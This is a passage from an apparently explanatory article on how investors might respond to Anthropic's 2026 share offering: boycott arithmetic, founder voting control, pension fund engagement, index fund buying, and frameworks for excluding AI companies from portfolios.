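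A boycott of the offering would have had to be very large to make it hard for Anthropic to sell its shares at the offering price. Investors ordered several times as many shares as were on sale, according to Reuters. If they ordered three times as many, boycotters would have had to withdraw two-thirds of the orders. The fraction needed may have been lower, because investors often order more shares than they want when an offering is popular.

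A smaller boycott might have lowered the price. At $70, the bottom of the range Anthropic first proposed, its 956 million shares would have raised about $67 billion, $12 billion less than they did. Anthropic could have made up some of that by selling more shares, and it had already increased the offering from 825 million shares.

The loss would probably have mattered less to Anthropic's current operations than to its computing plans. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, so revenue covered about 97 per cent of its operating costs. It could probably survive without new shareholders. But it has committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing, with partners including Amazon and Google. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, and in October its revenue was running at $81 billion a year. The $105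 billion covers about an eighth of the commitment.

New investors are therefore mainly paying for expansion. This makes refusing to invest more relevant for someone who objects to the speed of the race, since less money would mean slower growth. But other investors may replace the withheld money. The seven companies that bought shares directly all make chips or rent out computing, so they have commercial reasons to keep developers growing even if pension funds object.

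### Votes that shareholders can't win

Investors who keep their shares can vote them, but at Anthropic the founders hold most of the votes. The public bought Class A shares, which together carry 49.9 per cent of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1 per cent. The founders own only about 10 per cent of Anthropic, and their voting power won't shrink if that stake does, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which cites CNBC.

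Since the founders also own Class A shares, everyone else has roughly 45 per cent of the votes. The founders could therefore defeat a shareholder proposal that Anthropic restore its promise to pause, even if every outside investor voted for it. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so persuading four of the seven would presumably achieve more than persuading every pension fund.

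Shareholders have little say over the board either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders' votes decide the remaining seats. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace directors who won't dismiss him.

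Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from some of its usual rules. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve overlapping three-year terms. Saint-Jean found that shareholder votes had less effect on misconduct at companies whose directors serve overlapping terms.

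An investor worried about safety might still prefer this arrangement to ordinary shareholder democracy, because most shareholders presumably want growth, and the founders and the trust can resist them. The prospectus warns that Anthropic may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission.

That protection depends on the people in charge. Fortune (2026) reports that a nonprofit foundation appoints every director at OpenAI and that its safety committee can veto safety decisions. But it also describes a paper arguing that such guardians can damage the cause they are supposed to protect. Sam Altman still runs OpenAI, and the directors who did not trust him to lead a safe company have left.

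A lower share price would cost Anthropic's founders money. Their shares were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so a 5 per cent fall would cost them about $7 billion. But shareholders can't vote them out, and they are largely safe from a takeover.

### What public investors asked for

The most direct request came from Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds. In October 2026 he wrote to Amodei asking Anthropic to pause its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Daily Sabah quotes his argument that a company calling for prudence about the frontier should also be prudent about "the timing of an IPO".

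Levine asked Anthropic to forgo new money until it had fixed the problems, which would have been a powerful condition if investors had imposed it together. But he did not threaten to refuse the shares. His office said the city's funds would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index they track, so the letter was engagement. The funds had about $330 billion in assets and about $7 million in Anthropic, through private equity. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the letter. Anthropic filed its registration statement 11 days later.

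Levine had tried something similar with SpaceX in May, in Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), *Letter to SpaceX re*. His co-signers were Thomas DiNapoli, who runs New York State's pension fund, and Marcie Frost, the head of CalPERS. Together they represented more than $1 trillion. They asked for equal voting rights or an end to Musk's extra votes within seven years, a majority of independent directors on the board, and a chair other than the chief executive, among other changes. This was also engagement, and they showed how weak their position was by calling SpaceX "an unavoidable holding in our portfolios", the Miami Herald reports. Levine said they received no answer.

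In October, a coalition of investors with more than $11 trillion set out what they expect of companies that develop or use AI. According to *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott 2026), they want published policies, board oversight, evidence that companies carry out the policies, and assessments of their impact. This is also engagement, and it would become conditional holding if the investors tied their shareholdings to compliance. Ben Caldecott, who directs the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, considers the statement important but points out that it avoids the questions on which investors disagree. A developer could meet all four expectations while continuing to race its competitors.

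A few investors have gone as far as exclusion. AkademikerPension, a Danish fund with $25 billion, put SpaceX on its exclusion list in May and said it would also keep the shares out of its index holdings. It objected to the price and to what it called a "catastrophic governance structure", in which Musk would have about 80 per cent of the votes. Schwartzkopff reports in *Danish pension fund blacklists SpaceX over 'catastrophic governance'* that the fund would otherwise like to invest in SpaceX, and that it expects to own OpenAI through an index once OpenAI lists. This targeted divestment over governance also happens to exclude xAI.

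Krog (2026), in *Danmarks største pensionsselskab siger nej*, reports that PFA, Denmark's largest pension company, stayed out of Anthropic's listing because it saw "too great a risk". PFA seems to have meant the risk to its investment more than the risk of AI escaping human control. No large fund appears to have publicly excluded a developer because its AI was unsafe.

### Index funds buy without deciding

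Index funds can give a company shareholders who never chose it. Intropic, a firm that analyses index changes, estimated that by the end of 2026 index funds would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares Anthropic offered. At the closing price on the first day of trading, 30 per cent would be worth about $29 billion.

Index funds can buy many of these shares from other investors after the offering, so their money doesn't necessarily go to Anthropic. But buyers in the offering can afford to pay more if they expect index funds to want the shares soon. Automatic buying can therefore help a company raise money even when the index funds give it none.

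Index providers have different rules for when a developer can join. Nasdaq changed its rules so that SpaceX could join the Nasdaq-100 quickly, while the S&P 500 committee kept its requirement that a company make a profit for at least a year, according to Raimonde, Schwartzkopff and Marsh (2026), in *NYC Pensions Boss Says SpaceX’s Disregard for Shareholders Has ‘No Precedent’*. FTSE Russell said that SpaceX qualified for early entry to its main indexes. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly because of accounting for convertible bonds, so funds that track the S&P 500 may not have to own Anthropic for some time. New York City's funds, which track the Russell 3000, expected to own it sooner.

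A new company's weight in an index can be small at first, because indexes usually count only the shares that outside investors can readily trade. FTSE Russell valued those shares in SpaceX at about $70 billion, when the whole company was worth about $1.8 trillion. If $100 billion of New York City's money tracked an index in which Anthropic had a weight of 0.1 per cent, the funds would have to own $100 million of its shares, about 14 times what they held when Levine wrote his letter. The holding would grow as insiders became free to sell.

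Levine told Bloomberg that excluding SpaceX would be "very complicated". New York City had excluded whole sectors but had never divested from just one company, so divesting from only the worst developer would be more unusual for him than divesting from the entire industry. Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, had no plans to buy SpaceX for its actively managed funds, but its index funds could still end up owning it.

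AkademikerPension's decision shows that a fund can leave one company out of an index portfolio. Illinois's pension funds excluded many more companies when they asked Northern Trust for Sudan-free indexes. Nell Minow, a corporate governance adviser, recommends that large investors now ask for indexes without SpaceX. The main obstacles for a very large public fund are probably its own rules and the fear of missing out on returns. A former sustainability manager told Bloomberg that advising against SpaceX could be a "career-ending memo".

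### Where the AI industry ends

A fund that wants to exclude the whole industry has to decide which companies are in it. Caldecott lists seven large companies that make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index, which covers shares in developed countries: Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, the listed company that owns xAI.

The table shows roughly what a fund with $10 billion in that index would sell. It assumes that SpaceXAI's weight is negligible, because so few of its shares trade freely, and that the other six have equal weights.

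| Boundary | Companies sold | Amount sold |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Alphabet, Meta, SpaceXAI | $0.7 billion |
| Developers and cloud owners | those three, Amazon, Microsoft | $1.3 billion |
| Developers, cloud owners and chip makers | all seven | $2 billion |

The real weights differ, but even the narrowest rule removes a large part of the portfolio. By contrast, the University of Toronto had nothing to sell under its short list.

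Suppose the seven companies return 30 per cent in one year and everything else in the index returns 10 per cent. The index returns 14 per cent. A fund without any of the seven gets 10 per cent and trails by four percentage points, while a fund that sold only the developers trails by about one. If the seven fall by 30 per cent instead, the index gains 2 per cent and the fund without them beats it by eight points. Trustees with a duty to pensioners would have to be comfortable with either outcome.

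The narrow rule also fits AI developers poorly. A fund that sells Alphabet because of Google DeepMind also sells its stake in a search engine, while Anthropic isn't among the seven and OpenAI has no listed shares to sell. Microsoft and Amazon develop their own AI models, so they arguably belong in the first row. The wider rules more closely match how developers are funded. Cloud companies supply computing, chip makers supply hardware, and several companies of both kinds bought shares in Anthropic. But Nvidia's chips also go to hospitals and weather forecasters, and an investor who objects only to the race may not object to those uses.

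A revenue threshold, which funds usually use to exclude coal companies, would give strange results for AI. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX, which owns xAI, made $818 million of its $4.69 billion in sales from its AI division, or about 17 per cent. A fund that excluded companies with more than 30 per cent of their revenue from AI would keep SpaceX, and probably Alphabet and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising. It would exclude Anthropic, which has no other business, even though Anthropic got the best grade in the AI Safety Index and xAI got an F.

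Developers also pay each other. According to Augment, SpaceX's filing disclosed a contract under which Anthropic would pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than four times what SpaceX's AI division earned from all its customers in the first quarter. An investor who sold SpaceX because of xAI's poor safety practice and bought Anthropic's new shares would be financing one of xAI's largest customers.

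### Which beliefs lead to which rule

Caldecott thinks few investors have worked out what they believe about AI, and fewer have written it down. He directs Silicon Boundaries with Jakob Thomä of Theia Finance Labs, a research group. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* describes a "safe operating space" for AI, an idea from research on how much environmental damage the Earth can absorb. A boundary is the point beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. The first version of the framework has 45 boundaries in nine categories, including political stability, jobs, health and security.

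These boundaries can move, unlike the physical limits in climate science. A country with better training and stronger rules can absorb more AI than one without them. That makes it hard to use the framework to pass or fail companies. Caldecott's draft assessment finds that Anthropic directly touches at least 20 of the 45 boundaries, but a company can touch a boundary by making things better or worse.

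He proposes that investors start with 15 questions, such as whether to slow progress at the frontier, whether competition authorities should stop a few alliances from dominating the industry, and whether companies should do military work. Each has two possible answers, which gives 32,768 combinations. Since the answers tend to go together, he and his colleagues reduce the combinations to seven types of investor according to the danger each puts first. The types don't come with rules about what to sell, but some follow fairly naturally.

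| Type | Main worry | Rule that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety first | catastrophe or loss of control | exclude all developers, or hold on strict conditions |
| Security first | a rival power taking the lead | exclude developers from rival states |
| Fairness first | present harm to workers, children and communities | engagement, then targeted divestment |
| Growth first | moving too slowly | exclude none |
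| Power spread | a few firms or states in control | exclude or limit the largest companies |
| Self-reliance | dependence on foreign technology | favour domestic companies |
| Capital discipline | spending far ahead of returns | sell when shares are too expensive |

Different types of investor can hold the same shares for a while. One who puts safety first and one who thinks the industry is overspending might both have refused Anthropic at $83, but the second could buy if the price fell to $40. Anthropic would learn little from either refusal unless the investor explained it. The security-first rule would resemble the Norwegian commission's proposal on nuclear weapons in depending on where a company has its headquarters.

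Safety-first investors are the hardest to match with a rule, because they can disagree about what would make AI safe enough. Those who would be satisfied with independent audits of developers can use conditional holding, since a single developer can agree to an audit and keep its business. But an investor who wants all frontier AI development to slow down can't offer any one developer such a simple bargain.
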